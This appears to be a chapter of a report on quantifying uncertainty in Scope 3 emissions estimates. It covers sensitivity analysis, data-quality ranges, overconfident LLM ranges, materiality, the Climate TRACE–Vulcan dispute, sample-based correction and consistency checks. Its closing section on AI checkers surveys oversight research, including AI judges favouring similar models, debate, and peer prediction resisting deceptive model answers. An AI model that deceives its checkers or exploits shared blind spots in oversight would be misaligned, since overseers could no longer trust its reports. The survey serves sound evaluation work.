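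Analysts can then divide the variance among the inputs. The usual measure is the first-order index, Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y), where Y is the total and Xᵢ is one input. To calculate it for steel, the analyst fixes the steel factor at one value, averages the total over all the other inputs, and repeats this for many steel values. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of the total. It gives the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the steel factor exactly. In the example it is 64%, the same as in the table.

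For a simple sum with independent inputs, the indices add up to 100%. If they add up to less, interactions account for the rest. Suppose the company instead multiplies an uncertain tonnage of steel by an uncertain factor per tonne, each with an independent error of 50%. The tonnage and the factor then each account for about 44% of the variance, and their interaction accounts for the remaining 11%.

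Correlated inputs make the indices harder to interpret. If all the errors in the example move together, the index is 100% for machinery, steel and services, because learning any one error reveals the total. A reviewer who saw only the steel result might wrongly conclude that the other categories didn't matter.

Changing all the inputs at once is also a good way to find mistakes in the spreadsheet. Saltelli and colleagues say that analysts rarely run a full analysis without finding an error in the model. For example, if the total stays the same when the services factor changes, somebody has probably typed in the 2,000 tonnes by hand.

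### Turning data quality ratings into ranges

Most emission factors come without a range, so analysts often derive one from ratings of the data. They rate the data using a pedigree matrix, a table that defines good and poor scores for each aspect of data quality. The 2011 Scope 3 standard names five aspects, listed below, and gives example ratings from poor to very good.

To turn the ratings into a range, the analyst assigns each one a multiplier, with 1 meaning no added uncertainty. A common formula combines them as U = exp(√Σ(ln Uᵢ)²), where Uᵢ is the multiplier for aspect i. The 95% range runs from the factor divided by U to the factor multiplied by U. This example leaves out the basic uncertainty that fuller versions add for the type of input, and its ratings and multipliers are illustrative.

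| Aspect | The steel factor | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | From national statistics, partly estimated | 1.1 |
| Completeness | Covers most of the industry | 1.1 |
| Time | Several years old | 1.2 |
| Geography | From a country with a similar industry | 1.1 |
| Technology | An average over all kinds of steel product | 1.5 |

These five multipliers combine to 1.61, which gives a range of 0.75 to 1.93 kg per pound and 3,700 to 9,600 tonnes for steel. The combined figure is lower than the 2.4 that comes from multiplying all five together, because the formula assumes that the problems are independent and unlikely to all push in the same direction. Technology has the largest effect. Using a factor for the right kind of steel, with a multiplier of 1.2, would cut the combined figure to 1.36, while a perfect score for geography would barely change it.

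The method is quick and makes the analyst's reasoning visible. Its main weakness is that the multipliers are usually expert judgements, so the 1.61 is also a judgement, even though it looks precise. None of the five aspects covers the price the company paid, so an analyst who uses the matrix for spend-based factors should add a separate multiplier for price. If an AI model assigned the ratings, the reviewer should rate a few factors before looking at the model's ratings.

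### Where the input ranges come from

Companies have other ways to set ranges. GHG Protocol's discussion paper lists repeated measurements, default values from published studies and the distributions that some databases supply. But reporting any of this is optional under the 2011 standard. According to the paper, ISO 14064-1, an international standard for greenhouse gas inventories, requires organisations to assess uncertainty but doesn't prescribe a method. Organisations may describe the uncertainty in words if they justify not calculating it.

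*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is unusually open about its assumptions and shows how much a sensitivity analysis can depend on them. The paper estimated that training 5,227 AI models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, emitted 60,000 tonnes of CO2e, plus or minus 24,000. To find the main source of uncertainty, the researchers assumed errors of 30% for the amount of computation, 20% for the hardware and 10% for the electricity grid. A Monte Carlo simulation attributed 66%, 27% and 7% of the variance to these sources, respectively.

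Squaring each assumed error and dividing by the sum of the squares gives 64%, 29% and 7% without a simulation, so the simulation mostly restated the assumptions. If the team had assumed 10% for computation and 30% for the grid, the grid would have been the main source of uncertainty. The same is true of the running example, where steel supplies 64% of the variance because it has the largest estimate and all three categories have the same assumed percentage error.

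The team's overall range also depends on an assumption about correlation. The team sorted the AI models into three groups by how much their developers had disclosed, with errors of 10%, 55% and 120%, and averaged these errors in proportion to each group's emissions. The result is about 45%, which the team reports as approximately 40%. This average treats the groups' errors as fully correlated. If they were independent, the combined error would be about 34%.

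A second experiment in the same study is more informative. The researchers took AI models with good records, hid some of the records, and estimated the emissions again. When they hid the details of hardware and running time, half of the new estimates differed from the better-documented figures by more than 57%. They had assumed an error of 55% for such cases. If read as a range of plus or minus 55%, that would have included the better-documented figure only about half the time.

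The paper overstates how accurate these estimates are. It describes 90% of them as within about 1.2 times the documented figure, but it measures the size of the error divided by that figure. A value of 1.2 means an error of 120%, so an overestimate could be 2.2 times the documented figure.

The example company could run a similar test on suppliers that provide meter readings, estimating their emissions from spending alone and counting how often its assumed ranges contain the metered figures. Suppliers that keep good records may not resemble the rest, but the test would still give a better basis for the ranges than a round number like 50%.

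A company may also have a reason to choose convenient ranges. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer, who warned that modellers may "massage" the input ranges when an honest analysis gives an inconveniently wide result. A company can assume errors of 10% to make its estimate look precise, or errors of 100% to argue that a reviewer's correction is well within the range. For this reason, sensitivity auditing, an extension of sensitivity analysis for politically charged questions, includes a check on whether the analyst has inflated or deflated the ranges. A reviewer can do a simple version of this check by asking the company for the evidence behind each range and doubling the ranges that have none.

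### Ranges that language models supply

An AI model that gives an emission factor can also give a range, such as "1.0 to 1.4 kg per pound, with 95% confidence". In tests with known answers, ranges like this have usually been much too narrow.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from questions that require a rough numerical estimate, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. They asked small language models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for ranges at several levels of confidence. The models' 99% ranges contained the right answer only about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence barely increased how often the ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's did so 63% of the time at 90% confidence and 64% at 99%.

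The researchers corrected the ranges with a method called conformal prediction. They took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer fell outside the model's range, counting the distance as negative if the answer was inside. For a 99% range, they found the distance that about 99% of the questions didn't exceed and widened every new range by that amount at both ends. The corrected ranges contained the true answer very close to 99% of the time, as intended.

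The correction needs questions with known answers, at least 99 of them for a 99% range, and the new questions have to resemble them. Nobody knows the true emissions of unmeasured steelworks. A company could use published emission factors as the answers, but the corrected ranges would then show only how well the model predicts those factors.

Epstein and colleagues also tried a method that needs no known answers. They used the probabilities that GPT-4o mini assigned to possible answers instead of asking it for a range. This raised the share of 95% ranges that contained the answer from 59% to 89%. The method is promising for emissions, but it comes with no guarantee, and the team needed the known answers to tell that it had worked.

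Newer results are no better. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), eleven models estimated population statistics such as the prevalence of health conditions. Depending on the model, their 95% ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning did not consistently help. If the errors follow a normal distribution around the estimates, even the model at 44% would need ranges more than three times as wide to reach 95%. A stated range of 1.0 to 1.4 would become roughly 0.5 to 1.9.

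Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. Tripling every range would therefore widen some too much and others too little. Estimating a factor for an obscure steel grade is probably closer to the hard tasks than the easy ones.

A model's range still contains some information. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models on estimates in several fields and found that their starting guesses were about as useful as five samples of real data. If that held for steel, asking a model would take a few seconds and be about as useful as measuring five mills at random. But the study also found only a weak link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a narrow range is not a good reason to skip checking a line.

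### When the range is wider than materiality

A common rule of thumb sets materiality at 5% of the total, which here is 600 tonnes, the same amount that would change the lender's view. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the 95% range extends about 7,300 tonnes on either side of the estimate, or about 12 times materiality. The chance that the true total is within 600 tonnes of 12,000 is then only about 13%. To raise that chance to 95%, the company would have to reduce the error in every category from 50% to about 4%.

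Financial auditors have had the same problem for years. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined public companies' fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for, in *Extreme estimation uncertainty in fair value estimates*. Some of these estimates rest on management's own models because the asset has no active market. They found uncertainty "many times greater than materiality". According to *The Importance of Quantifying Uncertainty* (Eilifsen, Hamilton and Messier, 2017), a small and reasonable change to an input such as an interest rate sometimes moved the reported value by as much as 50 times materiality.

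Christensen and colleagues accept that audits are valuable and that auditors can use up-to-date valuation methods. But they argue that regulators and standard setters may have asked for a level of assurance that nobody can provide on such estimates. If an auditor gives high assurance that an account is free of material error, but a reasonable change of input would move the account by many times the size of a material error, readers may think the number is far more certain than it is. They suggest changing both the financial reports and the auditing standards.

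Bell and Griffin, in *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012), propose keeping the audit and having companies disclose how uncertain each estimate is and how accurate management's past estimates were. Audits and auditors' reports would change to match. The record of past accuracy would be very useful for an asset that is eventually sold, but it is mostly unavailable for Scope 3 emissions.

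Eilifsen and colleagues tested whether disclosure helps by having investors read about an estimate that was either fairly insensitive to its inputs or about 15 times more sensitive. Investors who saw only the sensitivity figures judged the two estimates about equally reliable. Investors noticed the difference only when they also saw the auditor's materiality threshold. Those who got only a warning in words rated the estimate as less reliable than those who got numbers did. So the example company should publish the 7,300 and the 600 side by side.

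Even then, investors who recognised that the sensitive estimate was unreliable were just as willing to invest in the company. Investors clearly preferred the less sensitive estimate only in a further experiment, where they could compare the two.

Disclosure can also weaken the audit. In an experiment for a doctoral thesis, Griffin (2010) found that auditors were most likely to require a correction when an estimate was both subjective and imprecise, but this tendency disappeared when the client added more disclosure. A practitioner could easily make the same mistake with Scope 3 and leave a wrong factor uncorrected because a note already discloses the uncertainty.

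Christensen and colleagues are right that a reader can't take assurance on such a figure to mean it is accurate to within 5%. But the 600-tonne threshold is still useful for mistakes that somebody can find and fix. If VAT included in the steel spending adds 1,000 tonnes to the estimate, the company should remove it, even though 1,000 tonnes is well within the uncertainty range. Raising materiality to 7,300 tonnes to match the uncertainty would let such mistakes through, even though the lender would still care about an error of 600 tonnes.

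### Checking whether the decision changes

A wide range isn't necessarily a problem. A lender using the figure can check whether its decision would be different at the two ends of the range.

Suppose the lender refuses loans to companies with more than 25,000 tonnes of these emissions. With the lognormal ranges, the example company has a less than 1% chance of exceeding the limit if the errors are independent, and about a 4% chance if they are fully correlated. The lender can go ahead without better data, as long as 50% was a fair assumption and no plausible model gives a much higher total.

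If the lender instead charges a higher interest rate above 12,600 tonnes, the estimate can't show whether the higher rate applies, because there is around a 40% chance that the true total is above that threshold. Steel accounts for most of the variance, so the lender could ask for mill records. But even cutting the steel error to 10% leaves a standard deviation of 2,315 tonnes, nearly four times the gap between the estimate and the threshold.

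The company's own decision about where to start is less sensitive. With independent normal errors of 50%, there is about a 29% chance that machinery really causes more emissions than steel. Asking the steel suppliers for data first is still the better choice, because steel probably has the larger emissions and its assumed uncertainty is larger. If machinery turns out to cause more emissions, the company will have lost a few months.

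A comparison between two estimates can be more reliable than either total. Suppose another borrower buys the same machinery and services but twice as much steel at the same price, and its emissions are estimated at 18,000 tonnes using the same factors. If the steel factor is 50% too high or too low, both estimates are wrong, but the second borrower still has the higher emissions. The comparison fails if the second borrower paid twice as much for the same amount of steel, so the lender should ask both companies how many tonnes of steel they bought.

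When the decision changes within the range and better data isn't coming, the lender can base it on something else. The loan agreement could tie the interest rate to the share of steel the company buys from mills that provide meter readings, rather than to the 12,000 tonnes. An auditor can check that share against delivery notes and the meter readings.

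## Can independent estimates and consistency checks stand in for the truth?

The example company can compare its estimate of 12,000 tonnes with a second estimate, measurements of some of its purchases, its other figures, or another AI model's opinion. Only measuring a random sample of purchases can show roughly how far off the total is, and that requires suppliers to share their records. The other comparisons can expose mistakes, sometimes very large ones, but a wrong estimate can pass them all.

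### Two estimates of the same traffic

In May 2026 a dispute broke out between Climate TRACE and Vulcan over how much carbon dioxide vehicles emit in American cities. Climate TRACE, a coalition co-founded by former US vice president Al Gore, estimates emissions around the world, partly with AI and satellite images. Vulcan is Northern Arizona University's inventory of American emissions and relies on official traffic and fuel data. *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and Dass, 2026) compared the two. Gurney leads the laboratory that produces Vulcan.

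Climate TRACE uses a machine-learning model to predict the daily traffic on each stretch of road from satellite images and a road map. It multiplies traffic by road length to get the distance driven, divides that distance among vehicle types, converts it to fuel using average fuel economy, and converts the fuel to emissions. In the version published in 2025, it also multiplied all the predicted traffic by 0.3255 to bring road emissions into line with national totals from EDGAR, a global emissions database.

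The totals for 2021, in millions of tonnes of carbon, were:

| Climate TRACE version | Urban areas | Climate TRACE | Vulcan | Difference from Vulcan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2024 | 599 | 222.7 | 125.7 | +77% |
| Published in 2025 | 260 | 113.4 | 232.7 | −51% |
| 2025 version without the 0.3255 | 260 | 348.3 | 232.7 | +50% |

The 2024 version used smaller areas with different boundaries, so its totals aren't comparable with the later ones. On the 2025 boundaries, a scaling factor of about 0.67 would have matched Vulcan's total.

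The study's headline figure is an average difference of −70.4%, which Northern Arizona University's *Climate scientist finds large errors in Al Gore-founded Climate TRACE* wrongly describes as emissions "70% lower" than Vulcan's. The study divides each gap by the average of the two estimates, so an estimate half the size of another has a difference of −67%. Climate TRACE's city figures were about half of Vulcan's.

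The gap between the final figures was also smaller than the gap in distance driven, because two differences partly cancelled. Climate TRACE's distance driven was 64% below Vulcan's, but its emissions per mile were 34% higher, partly because it assumed that cars get 20.9 miles per gallon, while Vulcan's data imply about 27. Even with totals this far apart, the correlation between the two sets of city figures was 0.99, because both put large cities above small ones. A high correlation with another dataset is therefore no evidence that the estimates are the right size.

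### What a gap between two estimates proves

Climate TRACE first defended its city figures by pointing to its national total. In Gizmodo's *This AI-Powered Carbon Emissions Database Has an Embarrassing Error, Study Claims*, co-founder Gavin McCormick gave that total as 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2e for 2021, close to the official 1.45 billion, and argued that a 70% undercount everywhere would have put it far below the official figure.

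Three days after the study appeared, Climate TRACE (2026) gave a different explanation. It said the study had used data from a two-month period in 2025 when the city dataset contained a bug, which hadn't affected the national figures. So McCormick's total could be sound even though the city figures were off by half. Climate TRACE says it fixed the bug in May 2025, though its release notes give 6 June. Both dates are months before Gurney and colleagues submitted their paper. According to Climate TRACE, its city figures have since differed from Vulcan's by 6–7% on average, and its county and national figures are within 1.4% of Vulcan's.

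In its reply, Climate TRACE doesn't say whether the bug was the 0.3255 factor, which Gurney and colleagues found in its published method and consider the main cause of the gap. The researchers report that Climate TRACE didn't answer several inquiries, and Climate TRACE objects that the researchers didn't share their results before publication.

If two estimates of one quantity differ by D, at least one is wrong by D/2 or more. The 2025 totals differ by 119.3 million tonnes, so at least one is off by at least 59.6 million tonnes, but the arithmetic can't show which. Gurney and colleagues accept that Vulcan isn't the ground truth, but they have other evidence for it. At 810 roadside counting stations, Vulcan's figures differed by an average of only 0.13% from estimates based on the observed traffic. Vulcan's national total for all fossil fuels is also within 1.4% of an estimate from radiocarbon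 in the atmosphere, but McCormick claims the same for Climate TRACE, so that comparison can't settle a dispute about cities. The strongest evidence was Climate TRACE's record of its own bug.

The same arithmetic applies to the example company's steel. Its spend-based estimate is 6,000 tonnes, and an estimate from the weight of the steel is 7,500. At least one of them must be wrong by 750 tonnes or more, which exceeds the 600 that would matter to the lender. Any gap above 1,200 tonnes would prove that at least one estimate has a material error, even though nobody knows the true value. The company then has to examine both methods to find the cause.

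### Why agreement proves less

Climate TRACE's current figures agree with Vulcan's to within a few per cent, which is reassuring, but the two sets of figures aren't fully independent. Climate TRACE trained its traffic model on American traffic counts, and Vulcan uses counts from the same source to spread emissions among roads. If those counts are wrong for some cities, both can be wrong in the same direction.

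This kind of overlap is common. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025), by the coalition's researchers, reviews 20 global emissions datasets and finds that 15 are checked for accuracy mainly by comparison with other datasets, while three others have no documented formal check. All 20 use some self-reported data. An error in the International Energy Agency's statistics, for instance, would carry over into both EDGAR and CEDS, another widely used dataset, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal it.

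Suppose two estimates of the steel emissions have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. The gap between the estimates then has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 3,000 tonnes and the errors are independent, the gap is typically about 4,200 tonnes. If the correlation is 0.9, the gap is typically about 1,300 tonnes, so the estimates look close. But each is still typically 3,000 tonnes from the truth, and averaging them only lowers that to about 2,900.

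Before requesting a second estimate, a reviewer should list what it would share with the first. Two carbon accounting tools that use the same database of emission factors will agree about steel, whatever the mill emitted. An estimate based on tonnage avoids errors from prices but may still rely on the same invoice. A US-only model and a multiregional one make different assumptions about where the steel came from, so comparing them mainly tests that assumption.

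### Measuring a random sample

Measurements can show how far an estimate is from the true value, which a second estimate can't. Lancellotti and colleagues compared Climate TRACE's estimates for power plants with monitored emissions from the United States, Europe, Australia and India. They report an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of CO2 a year across 7,163 plants, whose estimates range from 0 to 35 million. However, plants in countries without such monitoring may be quite different. A company that chooses which of its purchases to measure can avoid this problem by choosing them at random.

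Suppose the 12,000 tonnes come from 400 purchase lines, an average of 30 tonnes each. The company draws 40 lines at random and gets the suppliers' fuel and electricity records for them. The measured emissions are on average 3 tonnes above the estimates, and the differences have a standard deviation of 12 tonnes. Adding 3 tonnes for each of the 400 lines raises the total by 1,200 tonnes, to 13,200.

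The uncertainty of this correction comes from the sample itself, with no need to assume a percentage error for each factor:

- The standard error of the average difference is 12/√40, or 1.90 tonnes.
- The company has measured a tenth of the lines, so this shrinks by √(1 − 0.1) to 1.80 tonnes.
- For 400 lines, the standard error is 720 tonnes, and 1.96 times that is about 1,400.

The 95% range is therefore about 11,800 to 14,600 tonnes. It includes the original estimate of 12,000, so the sample is only moderate evidence that this estimate was too low. The range is also wider than the lender's 600 tonnes on each side. Narrowing it that far would take about 153 measured lines, which may cost more than the answer is worth.

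Auditors call this difference estimation. They compare the recorded and audited amounts for a sample of items, then project the average difference onto the whole account. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the same estimator for machine learning and acknowledge its origin in survey sampling. If f is a model's prediction and Y the measured value, their corrected average is

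(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ),

where the first sum covers the N unmeasured items and the second the n measured ones. Their range includes an extra term because they treat the unmeasured items as a sample from something larger. The company has its entire ledger, so it can average the predictions over all 400 lines and drop that term.

The method doesn't need a good model. If every estimate were exactly 3 tonnes too low, the correction would be perfect. But better estimates make the range narrower. If measured emissions varied between lines with a standard deviation of 60 tonnes, and the company ignored its estimates and scaled up the 40 measurements, the range would be about 7,100 tonnes on either side instead of 1,400. When the estimates are so poor that they add noise, the company can give them less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version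 that multiplies each prediction by an adjustable number, λ. The result is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the measurements alone.

The correction is reliable only if the measured lines played no part in building the estimates. If a software supplier tunes its factors on the 40 measured lines and the company then uses those lines for the correction, the differences will be small even if the other 360 estimates are poor.

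Sampling also handles rare, large errors badly. Suppose the only mistake in the ledger is the £1m steel order coded as services, which makes the total 1,100 tonnes too low. A sample of 40 misses that line 90% of the time, so the company finds no error. The other 10% of the time, the company projects the error onto the whole ledger and adds 11,000 tonnes. The correction is right on average but badly wrong every time. The usual remedy is to check every large purchase and sample only the rest.

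The "measured" figures also depend on how somebody allocates a share of the mill's emissions to this customer. The corrected total estimates what the company would have found by applying the same measurement and allocation rules to all 400 lines. If those rules leave out the ore mine's emissions, the corrected total will too.

### When only willing suppliers answer

Random selection achieves little if half the suppliers ignore the request, because the firms that reply quickly are likely to be the ones with good meters and good results.

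Suppose a company estimates a total of 12,000 tonnes for 400 lines. Suppliers of 100 lines would answer, and the estimates for those lines are 2 tonnes too high on average. Suppliers of the other 300 would refuse, and the estimates for those lines are 5 tonnes too low on average, so the true total is 13,300 tonnes. The company measures 40 of the willing suppliers' lines, finds that its estimates are 2 tonnes too high on average, and subtracts 2 tonnes for each of the 400 lines. This "correction" lowers the total to 11,200 tonnes and increases the underestimate from 1,300 tonnes to 2,100.

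More data makes this worse. With the same standard deviation of 12, the range is 1,400 tonnes on each side of 11,200. If all 100 willing suppliers answered, it would narrow to about 800 tonnes on each side of the same wrong total. The error doesn't depend on sample size. It equals the share of lines that nobody would answer for, times the difference between the two groups' average errors, times the number of lines. Here that is 0.75 × 7 × 400, or 2,100 tonnes.

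Angelopoulos and colleagues at first assume that the measured and unmeasured items come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails when suppliers answer selectively. They also extend the method to certain kinds of difference between the two groups, but a buyer rarely knows how the suppliers who don't answer differ from those who do.

The company can write the duty to provide records into its contracts, or pay for visits to a few of the suppliers who refused, rather than hope that they resemble those who answered. At the very least, it should show how much the missing records could change the total. If 30 of 40 selected suppliers answer with an average difference of 3 tonnes, the corrected total is 12,900 tonnes if the other ten estimates were right on average, and 14,400 if they were 15 tonnes too low. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting 13,200 with a note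 about the response rate.

### Checking a model against itself

Consistency checks need no suppliers at all. They test whether a model's answers obey relations that must hold whatever the true value is.

| Relation | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Parts must sum to the whole | The model gives 1,500 tonnes of CO2e for a steel order, but 600 and 700 for its two halves |
| Units must not matter | One tonne of steel gets a different answer from 1,000 kg |
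| Wording must not matter | "Hot-rolled coil" and "coil, hot-rolled" get different factors |
| A part can't exceed the whole | A mill's emissions from furnace fuel exceed its total emissions |

If a relation must hold, a failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong. In the first row, the errors in the three answers must add up to at least 200 tonnes, though nobody can tell how large each one is. The reviewer has to choose the relations carefully, because some don't always hold. For example, two small deliveries can cause more emissions than one large one, so if the estimates include transport, those for the two halves of an order needn't add up to the estimate for the whole.

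The best evidence on whether consistent models are also more accurate comes from forecasting, where the truth becomes known later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events and applied ten consistency checks to the answers. One check is that the probabilities that an event will and won't happen add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q if P happens, equals the probability that both happen.

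The researchers scored each violation by how much a trader was guaranteed to win by betting against the model's inconsistent probabilities. They also used a second measure based on how far the answers strayed from what random sampling would explain. They then compared the models' consistency with their accuracy on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions written from news articles, all since resolved.

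For all ten checks together, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The conditional probability check had the highest correlation, at up to 0.92. But the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, so the models that failed it more were, if anything, slightly better forecasters. Some of the overall correlation exists because stronger models do better at everything. The researchers tested few models, all from 2024. One of the best reasoning models among them, o1-mini, failed the check on opposites more than half the time.

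These correlations compare whole models. They could help a company choose between two tools, but they are not evidence that a particular answer is right.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by asking it several related questions and adjusting its answers to make them more consistent with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted checks, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their performance on other checks. The researchers point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes three of the ten checks.

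An emissions tool can do the same. Dividing 12,000 tonnes by £35m gives 0.343 kg per pound. A tool that applied this one factor to steel, machinery and consultancy would pass the checks on sums, units and wording, and would reproduce the company's total exactly. Doubling every estimate in a set that passes these checks gives another set that passes, so the checks can't detect an error that scales everything equally, such as VAT left in every line.

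Adjusting figures to make them agree can also introduce errors. Climate TRACE multiplied its road emissions by 0.3255, which was meant to make them consistent with national totals. According to Gurney and colleagues, this moved the city figures from 50% above Vulcan to 51% below. When an estimate fails a consistency check, the company should find out why before adjusting anything.

### Asking another AI model

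A company can have a second model repeat the first one's work and have a person review only the disagreements. This saves a lot of time, but it works well only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

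Suppose two models sort 10,000 purchases into categories and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 400 purchases. If they chose the same wrong category for 60% of those, they would agree on 240 mistakes. But if vague descriptions confuse both models, they might both be wrong on 1,200 purchases and, at the same rate, agree on 720 mistakes. A person who reviews only the disagreements would miss all 720. Numerical estimates have the same weakness. Two models gave nearly the same footprint for a Dell monitor, but both were far below the manufacturer's figure.

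Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to the judges' own. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, so this bias may be a growing problem.

**Critique** is more promising, because the second model has to name a specific fault. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but it also invented some bugs. If a critic claims that the £5m for steel includes VAT, a reviewer can check the invoices, and ruling out a false alarm takes a few minutes. But if the critic claims that 1.2 kg per pound "seems low", the reviewer has nothing to check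 that claim against.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In an experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), the debaters had read a story that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. A follow-up by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but results on other kinds of questions were mixed.

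The value of debate for an emissions estimate therefore depends on what evidence the debaters have. Two models with the delivery notes could usefully argue over whether an order was for steel or services. But neither would have the mill's meter readings, so a debate over the mill's emissions would mostly reward the more persuasive argument. Unstructured discussion can even make estimates worse, as when agents in Zheng and colleagues' study talked each other out of correct figures.

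Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without an answer key. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) designed it for people, such as customers rating a product. Each person's score depends on how well their report helps predict someone else's, so a random or evasive answer scores badly. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the method to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* and found that it resisted deceptive answers even from models much larger than the one doing the scoring. An ordinary AI judge did worse than chance in that setting.

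That result is encouraging for catching a model that has the correct answer and hides it, but in the steel case no model has the correct answer. If every model learned the same outdated factor from the same web pages, a model that honestly reports that factor will predict the others' reports very well and earn a high score for a wrong answer.

### Whether these tests carry over

Nearly all the evidence for AI checkers comes from questions with answer keys, such as multiple-choice tests, stories and code with known bugs. Even the forecasting study could show that consistency was informative only once the outcomes were known. Using these methods on unmeasured emissions assumes that they work as well there. They may work less well there, because separate models can agree on an unmeasured value by repeating the same convention or much-copied guess, whereas their agreement on questions with known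 answers often reflects the truth.

The assumption is safer for the parts of an estimate that people can look up. Suppose an AI checker reviews 10,000 purchase categories and marks 4% as wrong. People compare 200 random lines with the invoices and find that the checker missed six errors (3%) and raised no false alarms. Adding the 3% to the 4% gives an error rate of about 7%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. This is the same correction as for the 400 purchase lines, and it works even though the checker is mediocre.

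The company can test the checkers on the 40 lines for which it has measured emissions. Suppose two models agreed on 25 of those lines and disagreed on 15. If their estimates were no closer to the measurements on the 25 than on the 15, agreement would be a poor reason to leave a line unchecked. A test on 40 lines would detect only a large difference in accuracy, and the result might not hold for suppliers without meters, but the evidence would come from steel and machinery instead of exam questions.
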